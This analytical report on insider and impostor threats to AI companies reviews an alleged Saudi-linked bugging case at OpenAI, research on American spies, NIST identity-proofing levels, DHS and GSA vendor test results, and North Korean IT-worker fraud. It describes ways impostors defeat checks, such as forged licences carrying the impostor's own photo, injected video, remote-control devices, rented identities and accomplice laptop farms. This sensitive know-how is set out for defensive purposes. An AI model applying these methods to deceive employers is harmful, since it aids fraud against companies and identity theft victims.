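The connection with the Saudi state is the most disputed part of the case. Prosecutors said Alfozan was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) notes that the complaint doesn't allege spying. In a court filing, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

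Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, and prosecutors said the Saudi government had booked the family's flights. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay a bond of any amount, which Tse found troubling. But on 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

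The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. Prosecutors have since asked a judge to send Alfozan back to jail, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports. He still faces a single count under the federal Wiretap Act, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

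No one alleges a false identity here either. Alfozan had been a legal resident of the United States since 2020. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that his LinkedIn profile, in his own name, lists an earlier job at Meta. If the allegations are true, he could be a planted agent, a recruit or a man acting for himself, and he would have passed an identity check in all three cases. The nearest thing to a failed control was the rule on who was entitled to enter the room. OpenAI knew who he was and the rule barred him, but by the FBI's account he went in anyway.

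### When spies make up their minds

Both men are known because they were caught, and two cases can't show how often insiders turn before or after they are hired. The longest record on this question comes from government. The US Defense Department founded its personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, in 1986 because of John Walker, a navy communications specialist who had spied for the Soviet Union for nearly twenty years. Walker was one of a record eleven Americans arrested for espionage in 1985.

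PERSEREC has kept a database of American spies since 1987, and Katherine Herbig has published three studies of it. The sample has grown with each:

- 150 people in Herbig and Wiskoff's *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002);
- 173 in Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008);
- 209 in Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), which runs to 2015 and groups them by when they began to spy.

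Researchers generally hold that few American spies took their jobs in order to spy, and that most turned after the government had cleared them. The best-known cases fit this pattern. John Walker joined the navy in 1955 and walked into the Soviet embassy twelve years later. Robert Hanssen had been at the FBI for about three years when he first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence. Aldrich Ames had spent more than two decades at the CIA before he offered himself to the Soviet Union in 1985, short of money after a divorce. None of the three was spying when the government first checked him, and each approached the Soviets himself.

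Ana Montes was one of the exceptions, and she did great damage. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, while she had a clerical job at the Justice Department. She was already a Cuban agent when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency the next year. She worked under her own name throughout and rose to become the agency's leading analyst on Cuba before her arrest in 2001.

These histories support the general view but don't give a reliable percentage. To classify a spy as having turned before or after joining, a researcher has to date a private decision. The main witness is often the spy, who may benefit from a sympathetic story about debts or a bad year at work. People can also drift into spying, and someone who joined with divided loyalties but agreed to help only when asked ten years later could reasonably go in either group.

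The larger problem is that the database contains only spies whom the authorities identified, and because it draws largely on open sources, it also misses cases that were kept secret. An agent trained and planted by a foreign intelligence service is probably harder to catch than an indebted official who volunteers to spy, so the database probably contains too few planted agents.

Suppose that among 100 caught spies, 90 turned after clearance and 10 arrived intending to spy. If the authorities catch half of the first group but only a fifth of the second, there are actually 180 spies who turned and 50 who were planted. Planted agents would then make up 22% of all spies instead of 10%, though more than three-quarters would still have turned after clearance. The catch rates are invented, but caught cases probably do understate the share of planted agents.

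Vetting distorts the sample too, because applicants whom investigators quietly turned away never had the chance to spy. Such cases occasionally become public, as Glenn Duffie Shriver's did. He took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers, applied to the CIA under his own name, and lied about those contacts during the agency's screening. He never got the job, and pleaded guilty in 2010. If many applicants like him were turned away without publicity, vetting has prevented more espionage than a study of spies can show, and is partly why the records contain few planted agents.

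This history applies only partly to AI companies, because many of the people in the database had been through a government investigation before they got access to secrets. An AI company that does only an ordinary background check screens out fewer planted agents at the start, so they may make up a larger share of its insiders than they did of American spies, and the company would need vetting to find them.

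Foreign birth is a weak substitute for that inquiry. Herbig's 2008 study found that divided loyalties were an increasingly important motive, but 65% of American spies were still native born, according to a summary in Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy. Concentrating on foreign-born staff would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the spies. The figure doesn't show whether foreign-born employees were more likely to spy, because that depends on how many of them held sensitive jobs. AI companies also have a more international workforce than the US government, so the proportion of native-born spies there could be quite different.

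## How a multi-source identity check works

An impostor is the only one of the six kinds of insider who has to lie about who he is. In a multi-source identity check, the company looks for that lie by comparing several kinds of evidence, such as a passport, a live face, government records and the location of a laptop. An impostor may fake one of these, but the company hopes he can't fake them all.

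NIST sets out the procedure in SP 800-63A-4, the volume of its guidelines that covers identity proofing. It wrote the volume mainly for US federal agencies and the firms that check identities for them, but any company may follow it.

### Three steps for one applicant

Suppose someone applies for a remote engineering job at an AI company under the name Karen Doyle. A real Karen Doyle exists, with an American passport and driving licence. The company doesn't know whether the applicant is Doyle or somebody who has stolen her details.

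The company, or a vendor it hires, first works out which person the applicant claims to be, since many people may share a name. NIST calls this step resolution. The company must collect a government identifier, such as a passport or Social Security number, and should normally add a full name, a date of birth and an address or phone number. It should collect no more than it needs to single out one person. A thief who has bought Doyle's details passes this step easily because it requires only a consistent claim.

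The next step is validation. The company checks Doyle's licence for signs of forgery and compares its details with the records of the body that issued it, or of a regulated data company whose information traces back to such bodies. If everything agrees, the company has good reason to think that the licence is genuine and that a Karen Doyle with these details exists, but a thief with her stolen licence would also pass this step.

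Only the last step, verification, connects the applicant to the evidence. The company can compare the applicant's face with the photograph on the licence, send a code to a phone or postal address that belongs to Doyle, or ask the applicant to log in to Doyle's bank account. NIST doesn't let companies verify people by asking personal questions, such as the name of a street they once lived on. A thief can often look up or buy the answers.

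If the applicant passes, the company sends a notice to an address it has validated. If that address belongs to the real Doyle and not an accomplice, she may learn that somebody has used her name. The company also has to make sure that the person who later logs in is the person who passed. At the highest assurance level, IAL3, it must hand over or register the first login device at a supervised session. If that session is separate from the identity check, the company compares the person's biometric with the sample it took during the check.

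Some honest people can't complete these steps because they have lost their documents or recently changed their name. For the two lower levels, NIST recommends trained referees who can decide such cases, and it lets other people vouch for an applicant once the company has checked the identities of those vouching. It acknowledges that exceptions bring some risk and suggests limiting what these users can access or monitoring them more closely.

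### What the three levels require

NIST grades identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. A phone account or a company identity card is fair, and a plastic driving licence is strong. A passport with a chip is superior because the issuing government digitally signs the chip's data.

| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Remote or on site, with or without a human agent | Same as IAL1 | On site, with an agent attending in person or by video |
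| Evidence | One piece of any grade | One superior piece, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair | Same as IAL2 |
| Link to the applicant | A returned code, an account login, a small payment or a face comparison | Similar methods, with stricter rules for strong evidence; remote applicants must prove that every piece is theirs | A face or other biometric comparison with the strongest piece; the company also keeps a biometric sample |
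| Attacks NIST had in mind | Mass automated sign-ups, invented identities, stolen personal data | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery and stolen documents | Also advanced forgery, theft and deception |

An applicant can reach IAL2 without any comparison of faces. She could show a licence and a phone account, then return one code posted to the address on the licence and another sent to the phone. NIST thinks the posted code deters large-scale fraud because it takes an attacker time. It also warns that relatives, close associates and anyone who arranges to forward the victim's mail can intercept the letter. A company that buys an IAL2 check for access to a restricted model should therefore ask which route the vendor uses. NIST requires vendors to record this and make it available.

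IAL3 is also more flexible than its summary suggests, because the agent can watch over high-quality video while the applicant uses a kiosk with built-in scanners. The organisation running the check must control both the equipment and the place, which makes it much harder to feed in a fake video or hide a helper off camera. IAL3 doesn't require a more secure document than IAL2, since a driving licence and a bank account satisfy the evidence rules at both levels.

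### Documents, faces and official records

Inspecting a printed document tests whether it looks like one the issuer would produce. This test is imperfect over a camera. NIST allows automated systems to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.

A passport chip gives much better evidence. If a forger changes one letter of the name or swaps the photograph, the digital signature no longer matches the data. A valid signature therefore shows that the issuing government approved that exact name and photograph. The check relies on the government being honest and having identified the right person. That is reasonable for most travellers, but a hostile state can issue its own agent a genuine passport in a false name, and the chip will pass every test.

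A face comparison tests whether the applicant looks like the person in a reference photograph. NIST requires software that compares one face with one photograph to meet two limits:

- a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000, where a false match means accepting a different person;
- a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100, where a false non-match means rejecting the right person.

Performance for any demographic group may be no more than 25% worse than for everyone together. If the overall false match rate is 1 in 10,000, for example, the rate for one group may not exceed 1.25 in 10,000. NIST lists sex, age and skin tone as categories to consider where they affect performance.

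These limits are less reassuring against a deliberate attacker. False match rates usually come from comparing the faces of strangers, whereas an impostor can look for a victim who resembles him. He can also put his own photograph on a forged licence in Doyle's name. The software will then correctly report that his face matches the photograph, but this doesn't show that he is Doyle. Comparing his face with the photograph in the issuer's files would expose him, unless he had also tricked the issuer into giving him a licence in Doyle's name.

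A liveness test checks that a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a mask, a printed photograph or a screen. NIST requires remote systems to accept fewer than 7% of such attacks. Other attackers bypass the camera by feeding a computer-generated video into the connection between the applicant's device and the system that does the comparison. NIST considers every form of remote checking vulnerable to this in some way. It requires companies to look for virtual cameras and signs of manipulated video, and to have live agents make unpredictable requests, such as moving an object across the face. It acknowledges that these defences don't cover every case.

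Official records show that a person with certain details exists, but not that the applicant is that person. Checking them therefore works well against invented identities but badly against stolen ones. Doyle's tax and licence records will match the thief's application because the thief copied her details. NIST requires a search of death records, which blocks people from using the names of the dead. A living victim can sometimes help by locking her identity in E-Verify, the US government's system for confirming that a new employee may work in the country, as the FBI suggested in May 2024. But Doyle is unlikely to do so before she suspects a theft.

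### Phones, devices and careers

A code sent to a phone shows that the applicant could read messages to that number at that moment. NIST allows such a code to remain valid for at most 10 minutes, or 21 days if it is mailed within the mainland United States. Both methods assume that whoever controls the phone number or postal address is the person they claim to be. To test that assumption, NIST recommends checking whether somebody has recently moved the number to another device, how long the account has existed, and whether the postal address is a rented mailbox.

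Device and network data can show roughly where a connection comes from and whether someone has used the same machine to open other accounts, but not who is using the machine. The law firm Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) lists warning signs for employers, including internet phone numbers, connections that hide their origin, remote-control software, and small hardware devices that let someone far away operate a computer's keyboard and screen. With one of these devices, an engineer in Asia can work on a laptop in Arizona, and the employer's logs will correctly show the laptop in Arizona.

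Work and education history is not among the core details NIST lists, but checking it can expose people whose documents pass. In July guidance on North Korean workers, the FBI (2025) told employers to confirm past jobs and degrees directly with companies and universities. In January guidance, the FBI (2025) also suggested casual interview questions about where applicants live and where they studied. A confirmed job shows only that somebody called Karen Doyle worked there. If the thief copied Doyle's real career, the former employer will truthfully confirm it. If he invented a career, the reference may come from a front company, which the FBI says American accomplices have set up for North Korean workers.

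Proof of citizenship helps establish whether a person is entitled to access that a law or contract reserves for certain nationals. A passport is good evidence of nationality, while a driving licence usually isn't. But proof of citizenship adds almost nothing to a company's knowledge of who the applicant is, because a thief who takes over Doyle's identity can also claim her American citizenship.

Companies can also compare applicants with one another. The FBI recommends looking for employees who share bank details, and Skadden lists reused résumés as a warning sign. NIST permits searching a whole database for one face, which could reveal an applicant using two names. It requires a human reviewer to check any match before the company rejects the applicant.

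Checking for reused details works best against an operator who runs many identities. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that GitHub described one North Korean who controlled at least 21 personas across five countries, based on real people's identities. An intelligence service placing a single agent has less need to reuse details.

### The claim that several angles expose state impostors

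Trust Swiftly, a company that sells identity checks, argues strongly for combining these sources. In *ITAR Identity Proofing for US Persons to Access Restricted AI*, it calls having multiple angles "the clearest and quickest way to identify nation-state threat actors". ITAR is the set of US rules on arms exports. For people who use restricted AI models, the company recommends an IAL3 check plus proof of citizenship. It has a commercial interest in this claim and gives no figures on how many state-backed impostors its checks have caught or missed, so the claim still needs testing.

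Organisations that don't sell such checks give similar advice. NIST says that adding checks can increase confidence in an identity and protect against new kinds of attack. The law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers not to rely on government documents alone, but to combine them with biometrics, video interviews, codes and database searches. In its July 2025 guidance, the FBI asks employers to compare photographs and contact details with social media profiles and payment platforms.

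In July 2026, agencies from 11 countries issued a warning, which the FBI published as *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). New Zealand's foreign ministry also published the warning, and its *Joint statement on North Korean IT Workers* urges online work platforms to review documents strictly, require in-person interviews and detect anomalous information.

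This advice is respectable support for using several sources, but it doesn't measure how well they work together. The publications also overlap. For instance, Skadden relies partly on FBI warnings, so its agreement with the FBI shouldn't count as a separate finding.

Trust Swiftly makes a more modest case in its *Guide to Detecting Remote Insider and Proxy-Worker Risk*, which focuses on middling state operations. The company concedes that catching the best ones takes some luck. It also says it is difficult to detect a "rented" identity, where a real American passes the checks in person, then lets somebody else do the work for a share of the pay.

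The guide's most plausible argument is that a worker who is secretly abroad may resign when his employer demands a supervised check, because he can't attend or doesn't want to risk arrest. The demand could deter such workers even if the check seldom caught anyone, although Trust Swiftly provides no data on resignations either.

The company says it can ship verification kits to employees, and presents the service as meeting IAL3. But NIST's definition of an on-site check requires the provider to control the location as well as the devices. It is hard to see how an employee's home would qualify, so buyers have reason to ask the company about this.

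### How the evidence combines

The case for checking an applicant's identity in several ways depends on how much each new result should change the company's estimate that the applicant is an impostor. The company can calculate this exactly using probability theory, and the calculation is easiest to write in odds. If 1 applicant in 1,000 is an impostor, the odds that a given applicant is one are 1 to 999.

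Each result changes the odds by its likelihood ratio. This is the probability that an impostor would get the result, divided by the probability that an honest person would. For several independent results:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of result 1 × likelihood ratio of result 2 × …

"Prior" means before the checks and "posterior" means after them. Checks are "independent" if impostors who pass one are no more likely than other impostors to pass another, and the same is true among honest people.

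In an example with invented numbers, 1 applicant in 1,000 is an impostor, and each check flags 60% of impostors and 3% of honest people. An impostor then has a 40% chance of passing a check, and an honest person has a 97% chance. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds that the applicant is an impostor by the likelihood ratio, 0.40 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.41. One pass lowers the chance that the applicant is an impostor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,400, and three independent passes lower it to about 1 in 14,000.

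Suppose all three checks rest on the same stolen identity. The company looks up the applicant in a government database, a credit file and a commercial identity service, and the thief has a complete set of Doyle's details. Details that satisfy one database will satisfy the others, so an impostor who has passed the first lookup is about as likely to pass the next as an honest applicant is. The likelihood ratio of each further pass is therefore close to 1, and the chance that the applicant is an impostor stays at about 1 in 2,400.

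Real checks often fall between these extremes. The middle column of the table is for the case where an impostor who has passed once has an 80% chance of passing each later check.

| Checks passed | Independent checks | Partly dependent checks | Checks resting on one stolen identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 2 | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 3 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 2,400 |

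Out of every 100 impostors, about 6 would get through three independent checks, but 40 would get through three checks that all rely on the same stolen identity. A company that treated those three checks as independent would face more than six times the risk it had estimated.

The same mistake can happen within a single check. A face match is strong evidence only if the photograph is really Doyle's. At NIST's limits, a stranger would match her photograph once in 10,000 attempts and Doyle herself 99 times in 100, so a match would cut the chance of an impostor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 million. But if the impostor has put his own face on a forged licence, the match contributes nothing and the check depends entirely on spotting the forgery. At the worst performance NIST allows, 10% of forgeries and 90% of genuine documents pass, so the chance falls only to about 1 in 9,000.

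State-backed impostors can create this dependence deliberately. According to the FBI's July 2025 guidance, accomplices in the United States have helped North Korean workers by receiving company laptops at American addresses, connecting the laptops to American internet lines, setting up bank accounts and attending video interviews. One accomplice could therefore satisfy the checks on address, network location, payment details and appearance.

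Meeting people face to face offers limited protection, because stand-ins may also make contact in person, according to the 2026 alert as described by Pindrop, a company that sells voice authentication. If the stand-in is also renting out his own identity, his documents and official records are genuine, and all the sources match because they describe a real person.

A company should therefore care more about choosing checks that would fail for different reasons than about how many it runs. If a thief has bought Doyle's data, a fourth database adds little protection, but a supervised comparison of the thief's face with the photograph in the issuer's files adds a lot, because buying the data doesn't change the thief's face.

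Neither helps against a rented identity, because the real owner appears for the check. The FBI advises keeping images from the interview and comparing them with later meetings. This is more useful here, because the same person would have to keep appearing for as long as the job lasted.

Dependence also distorts the results for honest people. An engineer who moved to the United States two months ago might have a new phone number, an almost empty credit file and an address that doesn't appear in the usual databases, so three checks would flag her. In the example above, each flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.03, or 20. If the company treated the flags as independent, it would put the chance that she was an impostor at nearly 90%. But her recent move explains all three, and if they count as one flag, the chance is about 2%. AI companies recruit internationally, so they would meet this situation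 often.

A NIST assurance level is a category that describes how strictly someone carried out an identity check. It doesn't give the probability that the result is correct, and two checks at IAL2 can depend on quite different assumptions. To calculate that probability, a company would need to know how many of its applicants are impostors and how often impostors pass each combination of checks.

### Intent

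All the calculations so far concern the chance that the applicant is not who he claims to be. They don't measure the risk from Peter Hallam, the hypothetical engineer paid by a foreign officer, because he applies under his own name with genuine papers.

A loyal engineer with the same papers would pass these checks just as often as Hallam does. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds that Hallam is a spy unchanged, however many independent sources the company adds. An identity check screens out only those spies who are also impostors. If nine in ten spies applied under their own names, a perfect check would still admit all nine.

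NIST's procedure requires agents to learn to recognise signs of coercion during the session, which is the closest it comes to examining a person's motives. An agent might notice that somebody is forcing a frightened applicant through the check. But Hallam isn't frightened, and no step requires anyone to ask him what he plans to do with the access.

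## How often false identities get through

An identity check can't detect a spy who applies under his own name, but it should stop an impostor. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested commercial remote checks against forged documents, other people's faces and fake faces shown to a camera. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the US government, has measured how often such checks reject honest people. The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from North Korean workers who have taken remote jobs under stolen names, because there a state sent impostors to real employers.

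### Forged documents

DHS ran its latest tests, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in 2025 at a test centre in Maryland. It tested three parts of a remote identity check separately: inspecting a document, matching a selfie to the photograph on it, and confirming that a live person is in front of the camera. For each part, it set a minimum standard and a stricter goal. The table shows how many systems met the minimum.

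| Part of the check | Systems tested | Let through few enough fakes or impostors | Rejected few enough genuine documents or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document inspection | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Face matching | 16 | 7, when impostor and victim shared a sex, race and approximate age | At least 10 |
| Liveness | 18 | 4 | 10 |

Document inspection did worst in the DHS tests. DHS used more than 2,000 genuine identity documents from 23 states and Washington, DC, and thousands of fakes, according to *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* by Microblink, one of the vendors. To meet the minimum standard, a system had to keep its error rates below 10%, roughly what NIST allows. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine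 documents. That article mentions only documents from Maryland and California. If DHS tested only those, the results are a weaker guide to how the systems handle other states' documents.

The vendors differed greatly. The next table compares three of them. Incode's exact figures come from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The last column uses a hypothetical rate of 1 forgery per 1,000 submitted documents.

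| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Chance that an accepted document is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% | 1 in 110,000 |
| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% | 1 in 7,200 |
| An unnamed vendor | Over 10% | Over 97% | At least 1 in 300 |

The unnamed vendor's system accepted a larger share of the fakes than of the genuine documents, so a document it approved was more likely to be fake than one it rejected. A buyer who knew only its overall rejection rate could have mistaken it for a strict system.

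A company that buys identity checks may not be able to find its vendor in these results, because DHS gave the vendors aliases and those that did badly have little reason to identify themselves.

### Borrowed and fake faces

If an impostor uses a stolen but genuine licence, the document inspection should pass it, so the check depends on matching the impostor's face to the photo. DHS tested face matching with 1,632 volunteers and three smartphone models. Its minimum standard allowed systems to accept up to 0.05% of impostors and reject up to 5% of genuine users. Its stricter goal was to accept no more than 0.01% of impostors and reject no more than 1% of genuine users.

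Ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum standards and five met all the main goals. Paravision, another vendor, reports 26 false matches in nearly eight million comparisons for its own system in *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*. Three systems rejected more than half of the genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

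The main results come from pairing impostors with victims at random. When DHS paired people of the same sex and race and a similar age, the median system's false match rate rose 11-fold. At that rate of increase, a system that accepts 1 random stranger in 10,000 would accept about 1 in 900 of these similar people. The risk from a single attempt is still small, but an attacker with dozens of stolen identities can pick the victim who looks most like him, which is a harder test for the system than a match on sex, race and age.

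An earlier round of DHS tests found a similar effect, and also that vendors often misjudged how strict their systems were. DHS set a target of one false match in 10,000, but Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that 4 of 14 systems accepted random impostors at least three times as often.

Results varied more for liveness tests. The 2025 round covered six active systems, which ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, and 12 passive ones, which don't. Only one passive system met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, with a 1.7% error rate, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One active system stopped every attack but wrongly rejected 6% of real people.

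The earlier round involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the median system made errors on 2% of attacks with screens and printouts, but one made errors on 88%. Active systems wrongly rejected 20% of people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults.

These liveness results cover only attacks shown to a camera, so they are a poor guide to how well a system resists fake video that bypasses the camera.

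### What AI adds to forgery

AI image generators let people with no forgery skills produce images that look like identity documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on document fraud, describes a seller who pleaded guilty after supplying more than 10,000 AI-generated documents worldwide. It also lists cases where such documents passed the automated checks that financial companies run on new customers.

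*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) tested several openly available generators and found that their fakes could look convincing at first glance but failed to reproduce the physical properties of real documents. This flaw helps catch a fake only if someone examines those properties, and a remote check that receives one ordinary photograph may not.

General-purpose AI models may not be much help in spotting fake documents. *IDSPACE* (2026), which presents a generator of test documents, reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to tell generated documents from real ones. After seeing two, four or six examples of each kind, it was right between 52% and 59% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models may do better. The result is a reason to test a chatbot before relying on it for this job,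 but the experiment didn't cover the specialised systems that identity vendors sell.

### Honest people who fail

The GSA study, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), examined the whole remote process at once. Across the United States, 3,991 people used their own phones to photograph their identity card and face for each of five commercial products, in random order. All the participants were genuine, so any rejection was a mistake.

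The five products in this study wrongly rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of attempts by genuine users. NIST allows face-matching software to reject up to 1% of genuine users, but a person can also fail because of a blurred photograph, a document the system doesn't recognise or a liveness test.

One product rejected Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones more often than average, by more than the margin of error. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than others. Fatima and colleagues judged two products equitable across every group, but their test could miss sizeable differences. For the product with the fewest rejections, the margin of error was 4.5 percentage points either side of the average rejection rate of 10.5%. A group could therefore have been rejected about 40% more often than average and still counted as equally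 treated.

The rejection rates probably differ from those in ordinary use, though it is hard to say in which direction. Participants didn't learn whether they had passed, so they couldn't try again with a better photograph, as a rejected customer might. But Fatima and colleagues also left out people who gave up partway through, some for technical reasons.

Suppose a company uses the best of these products on 1,000 applicants, one of whom is an impostor. The product may catch the impostor, but it will also reject about 105 honest people. The company can't treat all of them as frauds, so it has to offer another route, such as a second attempt or a call with staff, which the impostor can use too. How well the company handles rejected applicants may therefore matter as much as which product it buys.

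Neither study measures how often an impostor gets through a complete check. DHS tested the parts separately, using fakes and impostors, while the GSA study tested the whole process only on honest people. Multiplying the DHS results wouldn't give the overall rate, because the parts aren't independent. A forged licence with the impostor's own photograph, for example, defeats the face match too.

### The engineer KnowBe4 hired

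In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that trains other companies' staff to recognise security tricks, announced that it had hired a North Korean impostor as a software engineer. He had passed a background check, reference checks and four video interviews, according to Security Boulevard's *KnowBe4 Unknowingly Hired Fake North Korean IT Worker* (2024).

The identity he used was valid and belonged to a real person in the United States, CyberScoop reported. The background check came back clean because it accurately described that person. The interviewers also confirmed that the man on the screen matched the photograph he had provided, according to Korea Daily's *U.S. cybersecurity firm detects a fake IT worker from North Korea*. But that photograph was a stock picture altered with AI, so the match did not show that he was the person whose name he used.

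KnowBe4 caught him because he began loading malware onto the laptop it sent him as soon as it arrived. According to the company's *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, the suspicious activity took place on 15 July, and security software on the laptop flagged it. When staff phoned to offer help, his answers made them more suspicious. KnowBe4 then shared its data with the security firm Mandiant and the FBI, which helped it confirm what had happened.

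KnowBe4 later stressed that it had caught the impostor quickly and that he had only limited access. The company sells security training, so it has an interest in presenting the episode as a success. Still, few companies would volunteer such a story, and the account is useful because it describes which checks he passed. If he had only done the work and collected his salary, the activity on his laptop would have given KnowBe4 much less reason to suspect him.

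### Christina Chapman's laptops

The prosecution of Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who helped North Korean workers from October 2020 to October 2023, shows what the same method can achieve at scale. The US tax agency helped investigate, and the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) gives the main figures:

- the workers got jobs at 309 American companies, including some of the largest in the country, and defrauded two foreign businesses;
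- the scheme used 68 identities stolen from people in the United States;
- it brought in more than $17 million for Chapman and North Korea.

Employers posted laptops to Chapman's house, believing that their new staff lived there. She kept many of them running so that the work appeared to come from the United States, and sent another 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Agents searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops, which she had labelled by company and identity. Chapman pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

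If the 68 stolen identities account for all the jobs, the workers used each one at four or five companies on average. A company that checked only its own applicants would have seen one plausible employee, but comparing records across employers might have revealed the same person starting several full-time jobs.

The workers also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, mostly without success. The announcement doesn't explain why they failed, and two agencies are too few to compare with 309 companies, so we can't tell whether the government's stricter screening was the reason.

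North Korea runs this programme mainly for money, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that the programme's workers had also stolen sensitive data and extorted employers. An impostor who wants a salary may therefore also steal its employer's secrets.

### Failed checks and missing ones

These cases should not be counted as more than 300 failures of multi-source identity checks. KnowBe4 made a real effort, but its checks all relied on one stolen identity and a picture the impostor controlled, so more checks of the same kind would have added little.

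Much less is known about what Chapman's 309 companies did to check these workers. Many of the workers came through temporary staffing firms or other contractors, according to the Justice Department statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Arizona woman sentenced for aiding North Korea in U.S. IT job fraud*. Those companies may have relied on the staffing firms to check the workers, and the firms may have checked very little. The US attorney in the case, Jeanine Pirro, criticised companies for failing to verify remote staff.

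The same statement alleges that the conspirators sent false documents to DHS at least 100 times. It doesn't give the purpose, which was probably to show that the workers were allowed to work in the United States. A records check for work eligibility is weak against stolen identities.

The cases are therefore good evidence that background checks, references and video interviews can't establish identity by themselves. They are much weaker evidence about checks that compare the applicant's face with a photograph from the issuer of the identity document, because nobody has shown how many of these employers ran such a check.

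In-person proofing would have made Chapman's operation far less useful. She could receive laptops for 68 people, but she could not have posed as them in front of a trained agent. A worker in China would have had to travel to the United States, present a document that would pass inspection, and match the victim's photograph, or else give up the job. The KnowBe4 applicant would have faced the same choice if he was abroad, as these workers often are.

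North Korea could respond by renting real Americans' identities, which a supervised check wouldn't detect. But it would then need a willing accomplice for every identity, instead of one woman hosting many laptops in her house. Each accomplice would have to be paid, and might make a mistake or talk to the police. Those expenses and risks could be enough to stop a programme that depends on thousands of workers. An intelligence service that wanted one engineer inside one AI company would need only one accomplice, so it could easily afford the payment and accept the risk.

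### The impostors nobody counts

The known cases don't show how often impostors succeed. Chapman's workers got jobs at 309 American companies, but how many applications they sent is unknown. About one in ten succeeded if they sent 3,000, but only about one in a hundred if they sent 30,000, which would make the employers' checks look much better.

A company cannot work out its failure rate from the number of impostors it has blocked. A company that has blocked 100 has missed about five if its checks catch 95% of impostors, but about 400 if they catch 20%. In the second case, it could still publish the count as proof that its checks work.

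Revenue figures give a rough idea of how much of this fraud a single prosecution leaves out. Fortune (2025) reported that thousands of North Korean technology workers hold jobs at American companies under false or stolen identities, and the United Nations estimates that the practice earns up to $600 million a year. Chapman's scheme, which the Justice Department called one of the largest it had charged, brought in about $17 million over three years. That is less than $6 million a year, or around 1% of the UN's upper figure. Other prosecutions account for some of the rest, and the true total may be well below $600 million, but most of these workers probably never appeared in any court case.

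The impostors in known cases are probably as unrepresentative as the spies who get caught. An impostor who loads malware on his first day is easy to find, as is an accomplice who keeps 90 laptops at home, but an impostor who quietly does the job well may leave undetected after a year with a good reference.

### False applicants at Anthropic

There is at least direct evidence that impostors apply to AI companies. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company publishes before selling shares to the public. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company has been, and expects to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities".

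This warning is stronger than most in such filings because it describes something that has already happened. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, and much of what they list never happens. The warning came about three months after agencies from 11 countries jointly warned employers about North Korean workers. Anthropic is an obvious place for such workers to apply because it pays well and its secrets are worth far more than the salary.

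The quoted warning doesn't give the number of false applicants, their nationality or the jobs they wanted. They may have been North Koreans looking for wages, agents looking for model weights, or ordinary fraudsters who lied about their names to get work. The warning also doesn't state whether Anthropic hired any of them, since "targeted" could describe either an applicant whom a recruiter quickly rejected or one who worked there for months.

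The filing also warns that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

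## Vetting staff for loyalty, and the problem of rare spies

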